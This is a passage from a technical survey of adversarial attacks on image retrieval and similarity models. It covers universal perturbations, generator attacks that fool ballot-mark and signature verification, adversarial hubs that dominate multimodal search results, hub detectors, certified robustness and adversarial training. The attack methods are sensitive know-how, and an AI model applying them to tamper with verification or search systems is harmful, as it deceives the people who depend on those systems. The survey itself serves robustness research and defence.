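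The perturbations were computed on 1,691 images and tested on separate photographs of Oxford and Paris. Across six models, the pairwise loss cut retrieval scores by 44% to 67% on average, and the listwise loss cut them by 48% to 68%. On the strongest model, a ResNet-101, mean average precision fell from 86.2% to 31.7% on Oxford and from 90.7% to 32.1% on Paris. Perturbations computed on randomly initialised networks cut the scores by only 2% to 6%, so arbitrary noise doesn't explain the result.

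The perturbations transfer well across images but much less well across models. The cut was 35% to 68% when the target had the same network with a different pooling operation, and 8% to 24% when it had a different network. Ding and colleagues add a regularisation term to their universal attack on person re-identification to make it less dependent on the architecture. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a universal attack on models that match images with text, which learns an l-infinity-bounded image perturbation and a fixed replacement word for the text on a substitute model.

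Li and colleagues also tried 100 altered photographs on Google Images, where 63% of the original results disappeared. They give no figure for harmless changes of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss the attack caused.

### Training a network to produce the perturbations

A generator is a network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it in one pass. The attacker trains the generator in advance, so attacking each new image takes little compute, as with a universal perturbation, but the change can still depend on the image. Wang and colleagues trained theirs against a second network that tries to tell altered photographs from real ones, and added a selection step that limits how many pixels change.

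The generator of Zhao and colleagues attacks pairs of images $A$ and $B$ in a verification system. Let $\ell(A,B)$ be the cosine similarity of their embeddings divided by 0.07, the scaling that the target system uses. The main loss over $N$ pairs is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i \big[\ell(A_i',B_i') - \ell(A_i,B_i)\big],$$

where a prime marks an altered image, and $\alpha_i$ is 1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other pair. Minimising it makes matching pairs less similar and non-matching pairs more similar. The loss has no hinge, so it keeps rewarding movement in pairs that the system already gets wrong. A smaller term penalises the generator if the average matching or non-matching pair in a batch moves the wrong way.

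The generator receives one image at a time, without the other image in the pair or the label. Its change to a ballot mark therefore has to work in every comparison that includes that mark, whether the pair should move apart or together.

Zhao and colleagues' l2 limit of 2.5 restricts the perturbation because the per-pixel limit of 16/255 alone would allow an l2 length of 5.5 across an image's 7,803 values. Removing the l2 limit lowered the system's accuracy only from 38.6% to 37.8% but left more visible colour artefacts.

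They trained the generator on 1,578 pairs of ballot marks with white-box access to the system and tested it on 394 other pairs. The table gives the system's accuracy and the average cosine similarities, converted back from the scaled values.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| PGD variant with an image-generating model | 66.0 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
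| Transfer from a substitute model | 73.6 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Gradients estimated from outputs | 91.9 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Trained generator | 38.6 | −0.17 | 0.23 |

After the generator's attack, non-matching pairs are on average more similar than matching ones, but the average non-matching pair still falls below the system's threshold, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.39. Most of the damage comes from rejecting matching pairs. However, rejecting every pair would give 50% accuracy on a balanced test, and the system's accuracy was 38.6%, so it must also have accepted at least about 23% of the non-matching pairs.

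On two signature-verification systems, accuracy fell from 100% to 50.0% and from 97.0% to 50.1%, which is what a system would score if it gave every pair the same answer. On a third system, it fell from 98.2% to 32.4%. Randomly transforming the input before verification helped a little, raising accuracy under attack on the ballot marks from 36.3% to 48.0%.

The generator's advantage at attack time is speed. The attack that estimates gradients needed 428 queries to the system for each pair. A white-box attacker with only a few images to alter gains less from the generator, since PGD needs no training and can tailor the change to each pair.

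### Adversarial hubs

The limit on how close a candidate can be to many queries matters less if the rival items are not close either. In spaces with many dimensions, a few points are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. These points are called hubs, and search engineers have long treated them as a nuisance. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, make them on purpose. They take any image $x$, collect a sample $Q$ of queries, and run PGD on

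$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, c\big), \qquad c = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{f(q)}{\|f(q)\|} .$$

The vector $c$ is the mean of the normalised query embeddings. The average cosine similarity between a unit vector $u$ and the queries is exactly $u \cdot c$, so aligning the image's embedding with $c$ maximises its average similarity to the queries. The attacker can therefore use $c$ as the only target and doesn't need to see the gallery.

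In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues search 5,000 photographs with 25,000 captions, using models that embed images and text in one space. On one of these models, ImageBind, a photograph altered using 100 random captions and a budget of 16/255 ranked first for 85.1% of all captions. In their comparison with natural hubs, the altered photograph ranked first for 21,136 captions, against 102 for the most frequent natural hub.

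Average cosines in ImageBind explain why this works. A caption has a cosine of 0.311 with its own photograph and 0.454 with the direction of $c$. The altered photograph reached 0.392 with the captions, so on average it was closer to a caption than the correct photograph was. A caption and a random photograph have a cosine of only 0.014, so the other photographs are unlikely to outrank the altered one.

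The attack exploits a direction that captions share. Its success rate fell from 85.1% to 11.8% when it targeted the single most central caption instead of the mean. Using more than about 100 sample captions added little.

Hubs are much weaker when the query is an image, probably because images are already fairly similar to each other (their average similarity in ImageBind is 0.292). On the CUB bird photographs, a hub ranked first for 5.5% of queries and in the top ten for 87.7%, but that gallery holds only 200 images.

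The attacker also needs to know roughly what people search for. Hubs built from video captions ranked first for 35.8% of the photograph captions, while hubs built from the bird data ranked first for 4.8%. Transfer to an unknown model worked when the attacker's substitute models included a closely related one (about 76%) and otherwise failed almost completely (under 1%).

An attacker can instead target one topic by averaging only the queries about it. For clusters of related captions, the hub ranked first for all the targeted captions and for 8.6% of the full set. For captions that share a chosen word, it ranked first for 28.6% of the targeted captions and 0.2% of the full set. The word-based attack was scored on the same captions it used to compute $c$, which favours it.

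A hub takes only one place in each list of results. In the ImageBind experiment, R@1 for the right photographs fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share found in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. An operator who monitors only the top-ten figure would hardly notice the attack.

### Detecting hubs

One countermeasure stores a bank of typical queries and lowers the score of any item that is similar to many of them. Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced the general hub's top-ranking rate from 85.1% to 0%. It mostly failed against topic hubs, because few queries in the bank concern any one topic. The cluster version still ranked first for 95.3% of its captions.

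Another approach is to look for the hubs themselves. In *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) run many sample queries and count how often each item appears among the nearest 20. They score each item by combining how far its count lies from the median, in units of the typical deviation, with other signals, such as whether the queries come from unrelated topics. In each of two image collections with about 5,000 items and ten planted hubs, the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs, and the top 20 included all ten.

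Habler and colleagues optimised those hubs directly as embeddings instead of altering images within a pixel budget, so the hubs may have been more extreme and easier to spot than real ones. The large-scale test is also limited, because the planted hubs came from the small collections. Those hubs scored 13 to 17, while 99% of a million clean web passages scored below 2.3.

Topic hubs are harder to find when a reviewer can check only a few items. Habler and colleagues planted ten topic hubs alongside 15 harmless general hubs. The general hubs filled the ten-item review list, so the scan caught none of the topic hubs. When they repeated the scan with queries from the targeted topic, it caught all ten.

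Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, dispute the need for scans by topic. They check each text document before it enters the index, using the share of $M$ test queries whose top ten it would join:

$$h(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[f(d)\cdot f(q_j) > \tau_j\big],$$

where $\tau_j$ is the similarity of the tenth-best document for query $q_j$. In a collection of 100,000 documents with 5,571 test queries, they set the limit at 0.07%, or about four queries. The check caught every general hub, and a separate check for each topic added nothing reliable. As they pushed topic hubs to stay out of other searches, the hubs also lost their own topic. A hub that reached 59% of its topic's queries never got past the check, while one that evaded it about two-thirds of the time reached only 7%.

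Pathak and Sharma attribute this to the fact that each topic's average query points in much the same direction as the average of all queries. The low limit probably matters too. A topic has about 15 test queries on average, so a hub that reaches a quarter of them already reaches about four.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. In the test by Habler and colleagues, the general scan ranked topic hubs above nearly all ordinary items, and missed them only because the review list was too short. Pathak and Sharma instead stop everything over the limit, which includes about 1% of ordinary documents and 86% of the most prominent natural hubs. The operator then has to judge those hubs by other means, such as whether the source is trustworthy.

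Detection drops when the attacker has to produce actual text. Across five runs, the check caught an average of 91% of documents built by swapping words according to the gradient, and 79% in the worst run. Topic hubs in a small, isolated subject could evade both the general and the per-topic check. Neither paper tests an attacker who spreads the effect over many documents, each reaching too few queries to stand out.

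## How can one tell whether an attack was strong enough?

An attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack might succeed where it failed. A lower limit takes a proof that no change below a certain size can work. For a whole test set at a fixed budget, the two kinds of evidence give

$$\text{certified R@1} \;\le\; \text{true R@1} \;\le\; \text{R@1 under attack},$$

where certified R@1 is the share of queries that the model answers correctly and for which a proof covers the whole budget.

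In the two-input example used for PGD, an l2 step of 0.2 reverses the order, and a proof shows that no change smaller than 0.146 can. The true minimum is 0.164. For a deep network nobody knows the true minimum, and most papers report only the result of an attack. A high R@1 under attack can therefore result from either a robust model or a weak attack.

### Robustness that disappeared

VisualPhishNet is a phishing detector that embeds a screenshot of a web page and compares it with screenshots of trusted sites. Abdelnabi, Krombholz and Fritz (2019) knew of no earlier attack on similarity networks, so they adapted the one-step fast gradient sign method, using the gradient with respect to the anchor (the phishing screenshot). They then fine-tuned the model for 3,000 batches in which half the triplets contained the resulting adversarial examples.

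Panum and colleagues attacked this model with five steps of PGD at an l-infinity budget of 0.01. Its R@1 fell from 64.0% to 42.8%, and they concluded that it was less robust than the earlier paper had reported. A one-step attack uses only the gradient at the clean image. The model had also trained on one-step examples, so it may have learned to resist that attack. Panum and colleagues don't report the one-step attack on the same R@1 scale, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the extra steps.

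The 42.8% is also an upper limit, because it was measured with the same one-positive push attack that may have been too weak on their own screenshot models.

In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) replaced a network's last layer with a vote among the 75 nearest training images in the embedding space. Fooling their best MNIST model took a mean l2 change of 3.07, which they reported was 0.77 more than the best earlier defence required. They measured this with their own gradient attack and warned that it probably didn't find the smallest changes.

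In 2020 Sitawarin and Wagner tested seven nearest-neighbour models with both the older attack and an improved one. Under the older attack, two of the seven seemed more robust than an adversarially trained network without a vote, which needed a mean change of 2.83. One was the vote on that network's embeddings, whose apparent advantage the improved attack removed. The other was a vote on raw pixels, which needed 3.32 under the older attack and only 2.19 under the improved one. None of the seven models needed more than 2.46 under the improved attack. (The test didn't include the model behind the 3.07 figure.)

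In Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 paper, one model, which used a network trained against l-infinity attacks, appeared very robust to the gradient attack. They then tried a boundary attack, which uses only the model's final labels. On the first 100 test images, it found changes averaging about 2.0, much smaller than those from the gradient attack. An attack with less information should not do better. When it does, the gradients are usually misleading, a problem known as gradient masking or obfuscation.

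### Checks for a ranking model

The simplest check is to add steps and random restarts until R@1 stops falling, keeping the most damaging result for each query. The evaluator should choose that result by ranking the whole gallery, because a higher loss doesn't always mean a worse ranking. Random restarts may not be enough, since Sitawarin and Wagner found that attacks on nearest-neighbour defences could get stuck even with random noise, so they restarted from wrong-class images.

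Raising the budget is another good test, because every model must fail at a large enough budget. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an l-infinity budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every query into the same plain grey image. All queries then have the same nearest item, so R@1 can't exceed the share of queries in that item's class. For 100 equally common classes, that is 1%. If the measured R@1 levels off far above this, the attack is failing. An R@1 that rises with the budget is also a sign of failure, since every change allowed at a small budget is allowed at a larger one. Panum and colleagues tested VisualPhishNet at only one budget, so their results can't be checked this way.

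The choice of guides matters more for a ranking model than for a classifier, which has a fixed list of classes. Suppose a query is 0.6 from its nearest positive. If the attacker samples a few negatives and the nearest is 1.1 away, the query's embedding has to move at least 0.25 before that negative can rank above the positive. If the full gallery contains a negative at 0.7, a move of 0.05 may be enough. The attacker should therefore pick guides from the full gallery and pick them again as the query moves.

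A thorough evaluation also uses several attack objectives. Testing Zhou and colleagues' resistant Fashion-MNIST model with embedding shift alone would have overstated its R@1 under attack by 40 points.

If the model has a defence, the attack has to take it into account. For example, Sitawarin and Wagner's attack on deep kNN sums its loss over all the layers at which the defence counts neighbours. If a system averages the embeddings of many noisy copies of an image, the attacker should average the gradient over noisy copies too. Testing the defended model only on images made to attack the undefended network would measure how well those images transfer, which is a much easier test for the defence to pass.

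The spectral norm of a network's Jacobian, which measures the most that the embedding can stretch a tiny input change, can also cast doubt on a robustness result. Sitawarin and Wagner found that it averaged 26.2 for an ordinary MNIST network, 1.8 for one trained against l2 attacks and 9.5 for the one that had appeared very robust. The last figure suggested, as the boundary attack had, that the network appeared so robust because the gradient attack was weak. Such comparisons are rough because embeddings can differ in scale, so the norm alone can't show that an attack was too weak.

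### Has anyone adapted AutoAttack?

AutoAttack requires class scores. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) adapted one part of it, a self-tuning PGD called APGD, to a model that decides which of two images is more like a reference image. They treated the two distances as class scores and maximised the cross-entropy. With two scores, cross-entropy depends only on the gap between them, so maximising it gives the same step direction as using the gap itself.

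The same approach should work for retrieval with a labelled gallery, where the nearest-neighbour classifier supplies the class scores. One of AutoAttack's two versions of APGD needs at least three classes, because it divides the score gap by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. It can therefore be used on most galleries but not on two-way choices.

The retrieval studies discussed so far don't use the full suite. Each uses PGD or Carlini-Wagner attacks with its own settings, which makes the results hard to compare. Other work may have adapted the full suite to retrieval.

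### The Empirical Robustness Score

Zhou and colleagues proposed the Empirical Robustness Score, which combines the results of nine white-box attacks, each run for 32 PGD steps, into one number. They convert each result to a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number means a more robust model.

| Attack | What they measure | Converted score |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one candidate, by altering it or the query (two attacks) | final rank percentile $z$, from about 50 | $2z$ |
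| Lower one candidate, by altering it or the query (two attacks) | final rank percentile $z$, from near 0 | $100 - z$ |
| Targeted mismatch, with a random target | cosine $z$ with the target | $100(1-z)$ |
| Embedding shift | distance $z$, and R@1 | $100(1-z/2)$, and R@1 |
| Hardest-pair misranking | R@1 | R@1 |
| Greedy top-1 misranking | R@1 | R@1 |
| Greedy top-1 translocation | share of queries whose first result stays in the top four | that share |

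Embedding shift gives two of the ten numbers, and the final score is the average of all ten. For the undefended Fashion-MNIST model, the numbers are 2.0, 5.0, 1.0, 5.8, 0.7, 23.5, 0.1, 0.8, 6.7 and 0, which average about 4.5. The shift distance of 23.5 makes up more than half of the total, even though R@1 after the same attack was 0.1%.

Zhou and colleagues leave out universal, transferred and black-box attacks because they assume a model that resists simple attacks will probably resist complicated ones. This is sound for an attack that has the same goal but less freedom. For example, an attack on a single image could choose the universal perturbation, so a perfect attack on each image does at least as much damage.

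The attacks used to compute the score are imperfect, and some attacks are complicated because that helps them search better. For example, the improved attack on nearest-neighbour models succeeded against models that had resisted the simpler version.

A model that resists one simple attack may not resist another. The table shows R@1 in percent after three of the attacks, and the overall score, for models from the same paper. "Shift-trained" models learned from images with shifted embeddings, and "collapse-trained" models learned from positives and negatives that an attack had pulled together.

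| Model | Clean | Embedding shift | Hardest-pair | Greedy top-1 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shift-trained with one-step attacks | 98.5 | 63.2 | 22.8 | 8.4 | 25.2 |
| MNIST, collapse-trained with one-step attacks | 98.9 | 10.0 | 66.4 | 25.9 | 31.5 |
| CUB, collapse-trained | 27.5 | 11.1 | 9.4 | 14.9 | 33.9 |
| CUB, undefended, distance-weighted sampling | 48.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 13.5 | 4.3 |
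| CUB, shift-trained, distance-weighted sampling | 6.3 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 20.6 |

The collapse-trained MNIST model keeps 66.4% under hardest-pair misranking but only 10.0% under embedding shift. Compared with it, the shift-trained model looks 53 points better if an evaluator runs only the shift attack and 44 points worse if they run only the hardest-pair attack. If the attacker can choose the attack, the models keep at most 8.4% and 10.0%, so they are about equally weak. Their overall scores, 25.2 and 31.5, make both look stronger.

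An attacker who knows the model has no reason to use a weak attack, so the worst result matters more than the average. If different attacks break different queries, the share of queries that survive every attack is even lower than the worst result. Zhou and colleagues don't report that share, but it can't exceed the lowest R@1, so it is at most 9.4% for the collapse-trained CUB model, which scores 33.9.

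The last two rows show a more serious problem. The shift-trained model gets 94% of clean queries wrong, compared with about half for the undefended model, but it scores almost five times as high. More than four-fifths of its score comes from the 99 points it gets for shift distance, because its mean embedding shift is 0.013, and the 71 it gets for resisting the attack that lowers a candidate's rank by altering the query. After the targeted mismatch attack, the mean cosine between a query and a random target is 1.000. The attack could hardly have moved the query, so the two images must already have had nearly identical embeddings. The model has mapped almost all images to the same point, so an attack can't move them far and the ranking is useless.

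Zhou and colleagues recognise that a model can reduce embedding shift by shrinking its embedding space. On Fashion-MNIST, a model they trained directly to suppress the shift had a mean shift of 0.022, compared with 0.450 for the collapse-trained model. However, its R@1 after the shift attack was lower, 51.4% against 58.5%. An evaluator should therefore compare the shift with the distances between classes and report clean R@1 next to any robustness score.

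### From a Lipschitz constant to a guarantee

A proof has to cover every possible change to the input. Panum and colleagues do this with the lemma that gave the bound of 0.146 in the two-input example. It rests on the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which the network can stretch an input change. If $\mu$ is the norm that measures the change, then for any two inputs $x$ and $z$,

$$d(x,z) \le L\,\mu(x-z),$$

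where $d$ is the distance between their embeddings. Let $a_i$ be the gallery item nearest to a query $z$, and suppose that every other item $a_j$ is farther away by more than a separation $s$, so that $d(a_j,z) > d(a_i,z) + s$. (Panum and colleagues write $\delta$ for $s$.) The lemma states that if $L \le s/(2\varepsilon)$, no change of size at most $\varepsilon$ can alter which item is nearest.

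To prove it, let $x$ be the altered query, with $\mu(x-z) \le \varepsilon$. The triangle inequality, the separation and the triangle inequality again give

$$
\begin{aligned}
d(a_j,x) &\ge d(a_j,z) - d(x,z) \\
&> d(a_i,z) + s - d(x,z) \\
&\ge d(a_i,x) + s - 2\,d(x,z) \\
&\ge d(a_i,x) + s - 2L\varepsilon \;\ge\; d(a_i,x).
\end{aligned}
$$

The item $a_i$ is therefore still the nearest.

The guaranteed radius $s/(2L)$ depends only on the ratio of $s$ to $L$. Multiplying all of a network's embeddings by 0.1 reduces both its Lipschitz constant and every separation tenfold, so the radius stays the same. The Empirical Robustness Score lacks this property because it gives smaller shifts higher scores, whatever the separation.

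The lemma is stricter than R@1 requires, since it guarantees that the nearest item stays the same. Suppose the two nearest photographs of the right person are 0.30 and 0.31 from the query, and the nearest photograph of anyone else is 0.90 away. The separation is 0.01, so the lemma gives a radius of just under $0.005/L$. But even if the two photographs swap places, the search still finds the right person. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) proves a version that guarantees only that the nearest item's class stays the same. It uses the margin between the nearest negative and the nearest positive, which is 0.60 here, so the radius becomes $0.30/L$, 60 times as large.

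The remaining difficulty is finding a small $L$ for a deep network. Sitawarin and Wagner trained a network whose $L$ is at most 1 and classified MNIST digits by their nearest neighbour in its embedding space. With the first layer as the embedding, the model was 97% accurate and had a mean guaranteed radius of 0.86. It provably withstood every l2 change below 0.5 on 80% of the test images and every change below 1 on 36%. Their gradient attack needed a mean change of 1.82, so the true mean of the smallest successful change lies between 0.86 and 1.82. They attribute the gap to both the loose bound and the attack.

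### Certifying image retrieval

Wu and colleagues get a guarantee for a large retrieval network without restricting how it is built. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, embed each noisy copy with the original network $h$, and use the average as the new embedding:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[h(x+z)\big].$$

Two similar images produce largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so their averages can't differ much. If the original embeddings have unit length, the Lipschitz constant of $g$ is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, or about 3.2 for $\sigma = 0.25$. A tighter version of this argument gives the certified radius

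$$r = 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{8}\right),$$

where $m$ is the margin between the nearest negative and the nearest positive under $g$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of 0.5 gives a radius of about 0.31 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.08 for $\sigma = 0.25$.

The exact average is impossible to compute, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which takes about three minutes on one graphics processor. They subtract an allowance for sampling error so that the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99%. For embeddings of 128 numbers, the allowance is about 0.07, and any query with a smaller margin gets no certificate. As a result, about 4% of the product photographs that the estimated model had ranked correctly got no certificate, compared with 14% when they used 10,000 copies.

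In tests on product photographs, small values of the noise level $\sigma$ certified many queries at small radii but none at large ones. Raising $\sigma$ certified larger radii but produced more wrong rankings. Training the network on noisy images helped at every setting. The guarantee covers only the averaged model, not the original network.

Even for a perfect model, the certified radius can't exceed $1.35\sigma$, because the averaged embeddings have length at most 1 and the margin is therefore at most 2. The largest $\sigma$ that Wu and colleagues tried was 1, which is as large as the whole pixel range. A change of 1/255 to every input value of a 224 by 224 colour image has an l2 norm of 1.52, so the certificate can't cover it at any noise level they tested. Kira and colleagues defeated two place-recognition models with changes of that size.

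### Certifying a similarity judgment

LipSim replaces the averaging with a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained the network to imitate the embeddings of DreamSim, which measures image similarity as the cosine distance between joined embeddings from three large vision networks, DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP. They then fine-tuned it on NIGHT, a data set of human similarity judgments. Each example has a reference image $x$ and two variations, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and people chose the variation that looked more like the reference. The model has to make the same choice, so each triplet is a two-way classification problem.

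Ghazanfari and colleagues altered only the reference image and attacked each model with APGD. The table gives the percentage of choices that still agreed with the human label.

| l2 budget | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| DINO | 94.5 | 81.9 | 59.0 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| LipSim | 85.6 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 72.2 | 61.8 |

DreamSim is the most accurate of the three on clean images but the least accurate under attack. The attack is clearly strong enough for DreamSim, because it leaves almost no correct choices. Its strength against LipSim is harder to judge, because LipSim is still right on 61.8% of the triplets at the largest budget tested. A larger budget would show whether the attack can defeat LipSim.

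The certificate doesn't depend on the attack. Suppose people chose $x_1$, and let $M$ be the cosine distance from $x$ to $x_0$ minus the cosine distance from $x$ to $x_1$. For unit embeddings,

$$M(x) = f(x)\cdot\big(f(x_1) - f(x_0)\big).$$

A change $\delta$ to the reference moves $f(x)$ by at most $\|\delta\|_2$, so it lowers $M$ by at most $\|\delta\|_2\,\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|_2$. The choice therefore can't change while

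$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M(x)}{\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|_2}.$$

This is the distance from $f(x)$ to the plane of points equally far from the two options, the same quantity that gave the bound of 0.158 in the two-input example. If the two cosine distances are 0.3 and 0.2 and the options' embeddings are 0.4 apart, the radius is 0.25. The lemma of Panum and colleagues gives only 0.07 for the same triplet, because it allows for the query moving directly away from one option and directly towards the other at once, which is usually impossible.

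The next table gives the percentage of triplets that LipSim classifies correctly with a certificate at three l2 radii. The margin is a parameter of the hinge loss used in fine-tuning.

| Margin in training | Clean | Radius 36/255 (0.14) | Radius 72/255 (0.28) | Radius 108/255 (0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.4 | 83.3 | 65.4 | 43.7 | 21.1 |
| 0.5 | 82.9 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 23.5 |

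A larger training margin doubles the share of triplets certified at the largest radius but lowers the score on clean images by 2.7 points. The model in the first row has the same clean score as the LipSim model in the attack table, so they are presumably the same model. Its certificates cover 11.2% of the triplets at a radius of 0.42, while the attack leaves 82.9% correct at 0.5. Accuracy under the strongest possible attack near these radii could be almost anywhere between those two figures.

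The calculation in the embedding space is nearly exact, so most of this gap must come from the network or the attack. A constant of 1 limits how much the network can stretch any change to any image, but the network may stretch changes to a typical photograph much less. In that case LipSim is far more robust than its certificates show. The attack may also be failing to find changes that would succeed.

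The certificate assumes that the attacker alters the reference, which corresponds to the query in retrieval. If the attacker alters one of the options instead, that option's distance can change by up to $\|\delta\|_2$, and the guaranteed radius becomes $M$, or 0.1 in the example. For retrieval, an evaluator could compute the radius for the nearest right item against every wrong item in the gallery and take the smallest. Ghazanfari and colleagues tested retrieval on 500 photographs but show only example results under attack, without an R@1 or a certificate.

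## Which attack should be used in adversarial training?

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. An inner attack alters the images in the current batch to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed, and an outer update then changes the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. For a classifier with weights $\theta$, Mądry and colleagues write this as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big].$$

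Adversarial training of a classifier usually uses PGD on the training loss as the inner attack. Pair and triplet losses complicate this because one must choose which of the two or three images to alter, and because an attack that maximizes the loss can ruin the embedding space.

### Three formulations

Panum and colleagues write the robust training problem in three ways. The literal version alters every image in the data set at once. With $\ell$ for the contrastive loss of a pair and $z_i$ for any image within the budget of $x_i$, it is

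$$\min_\theta \; \max_{z_1,\dots,z_n} \; \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \ell(z_i, z_j).$$

Because the maximum stands outside the sum, a change to one image affects its loss with all the others, and training in small batches can't solve the problem. Moving the maximum inside the sum gives a version that handles each pair separately and alters only one of its images:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \; \max_{\|z-x_j\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(x_i, z).$$

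The last version keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty on the embedding shift, the distance an attack can move an image's embedding:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[ \hat\ell(x_i) + \lambda \max_{\|z-x_i\| \le \varepsilon} d(z, x_i) \Big],$$

where $\hat\ell(x_i)$ is the average loss of $x_i$ with the rest of the data.

In their experiments, Panum and colleagues perturb only the positive in each pair or triplet, because training can become unstable when a negative gets too close to the anchor. The attack takes one gradient step from a randomly perturbed copy of the positive, so it adds one forward and backward pass to each update, whereas five-step PGD would add five. Earlier work on classifiers found that one-step training gives about as much robustness as PGD training if it is stopped early enough.

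The table gives R@1 in percent for models trained with and without the attack, at an l-infinity budget of 0.01. The test attack is the five-step PGD that pushes each query away from its nearest positive.

| Data set | Training loss | Clean, normal training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, normal training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | contrastive | 59.1 | 58.2 | 3.9 | 20.3 |
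| CUB200 | triplet | 59.3 | 53.4 | 4.0 | 16.9 |
| CARS196 | contrastive | 74.0 | 72.1 | 1.4 | 35.7 |
| CARS196 | triplet | 74.0 | 71.9 | 0.7 | 36.2 |
| SOP | contrastive | 71.8 | 66.7 | 0.7 | 53.6 |
| SOP | triplet | 69.6 | 64.0 | 0.2 | 39.3 |
| VisualPhish | contrastive | 78.2 | 76.8 | 35.7 | 56.7 |
| VisualPhish | triplet | 81.9 | 79.1 | 20.8 | 54.7 |

The best result is on product photographs (SOP), where R@1 under attack rises from 0.7% to 53.6% and clean R@1 falls by only 5 points. These figures probably overstate the robustness, because the test attack has nearly the same objective as the training attack. Both increase the distance between two images of the same class. The perturbation budget is also small, about a third of the 8/255 used in later retrieval work.

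### Model collapse

Zhou and colleagues found that direct min-max training on the triplet loss fails at larger budgets. The network maps all images to nearly the same point, which is known as model collapse.

The triplet loss itself explains why. Define the hardness of a triplet as

$$H = d(a,p) - d(a,n),$$

which is positive when the negative is closer to the anchor than the positive. While the loss is active it equals $H + m$, where $m$ is the margin. If all embeddings coincide, every distance is zero and every triplet has a loss of exactly $m$. Collapse is therefore an improvement for the optimiser whenever the attack keeps the average loss above $m$.

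Suppose the triplet margin is 0.2 and an attack leaves the positive at a distance of 1.0 and the negative at 0.7. The loss is 0.5. Halving all distances lowers it to 0.35, and collapsing all embeddings to a single point lowers it to 0.2. If the attack stops earlier, with the positive at 0.7 and the negative at 0.8, the loss is 0.1, and shrinking the distances raises it.

Training can avoid collapse if the inner attack makes triplets harder without making the average triplet too hard. The main defences for ranking models differ in how they limit the attack.

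### Shifting embeddings and pulling them together

Embedding-shifted triplets are the earliest of these defences. Zhou and colleagues replace each image in the triplet with a copy whose embedding has moved as far as possible from its original position:

$$L_{\text{EST}} = L_{\text{triplet}}(\tilde a, \tilde p, \tilde n), \qquad \tilde x = x + \arg\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} d(x+r,\, x).$$

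This doesn't cause collapse, because the attack ignores the triplet and may lower its loss as easily as raise it. For the same reason, some hard triplets become easy and no longer help train the network, while others produce gradients that point the wrong way. For example, if an anchor sits at 0 on a line with a negative at 1, and the attack moves the anchor to 2, the update pushes the negative away from 2 and therefore towards the clean anchor.

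On CUB200, embedding-shifted training with eight PGD steps gave a clean R@1 of 37.1%, but 32 steps gave only 8.5%. Leaving the anchor unperturbed removes much of the problem. On SOP, this change raised the Empirical Robustness Score (ERS), the average result over a set of attacks on a scale from 0 to 100, from 31.7 to 47.2, and clean R@1 also rose slightly.

Zhou and colleagues also tried adding the largest embedding shift of each image to the ordinary triplet loss, which is essentially Panum and colleagues' penalty version. On Fashion-MNIST, this gave a clean R@1 of 71.2%, compared with 79.4% for the anti-collapse triplets they chose.

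Anti-collapse triplets use an attack with a definite direction. The attack leaves the anchor clean and pulls the positive and negative towards each other:

$$(r_p, r_n) = \arg\min_{\|r_p\|_\infty,\, \|r_n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(p+r_p) - f(n+r_n)\|_2 .$$

The network then trains on the triplet loss of $a$, $p+r_p$ and $n+r_n$, which separates the positive and negative again. If the attack succeeds completely, the positive and negative are equally far from the anchor, so the hardness is zero and the loss is $m$. The attack therefore naturally stops at the point beyond which the network could lower its loss by collapsing the embeddings.

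This defence needs a strong optimiser, because the network learns little if the attack barely moves the two images. With one step instead of 32, its ERS on SOP fell from 50.8 to 40.5, though clean R@1 rose from 47.5% to 53.6%. Single-step training on embedding-shifted triplets gave an ERS of 5.8, barely above the undefended model's 4.0. The one-step attack that worked well for Panum and colleagues at a budget of 0.01 may be too weak at 8/255, though their training objective also differed.

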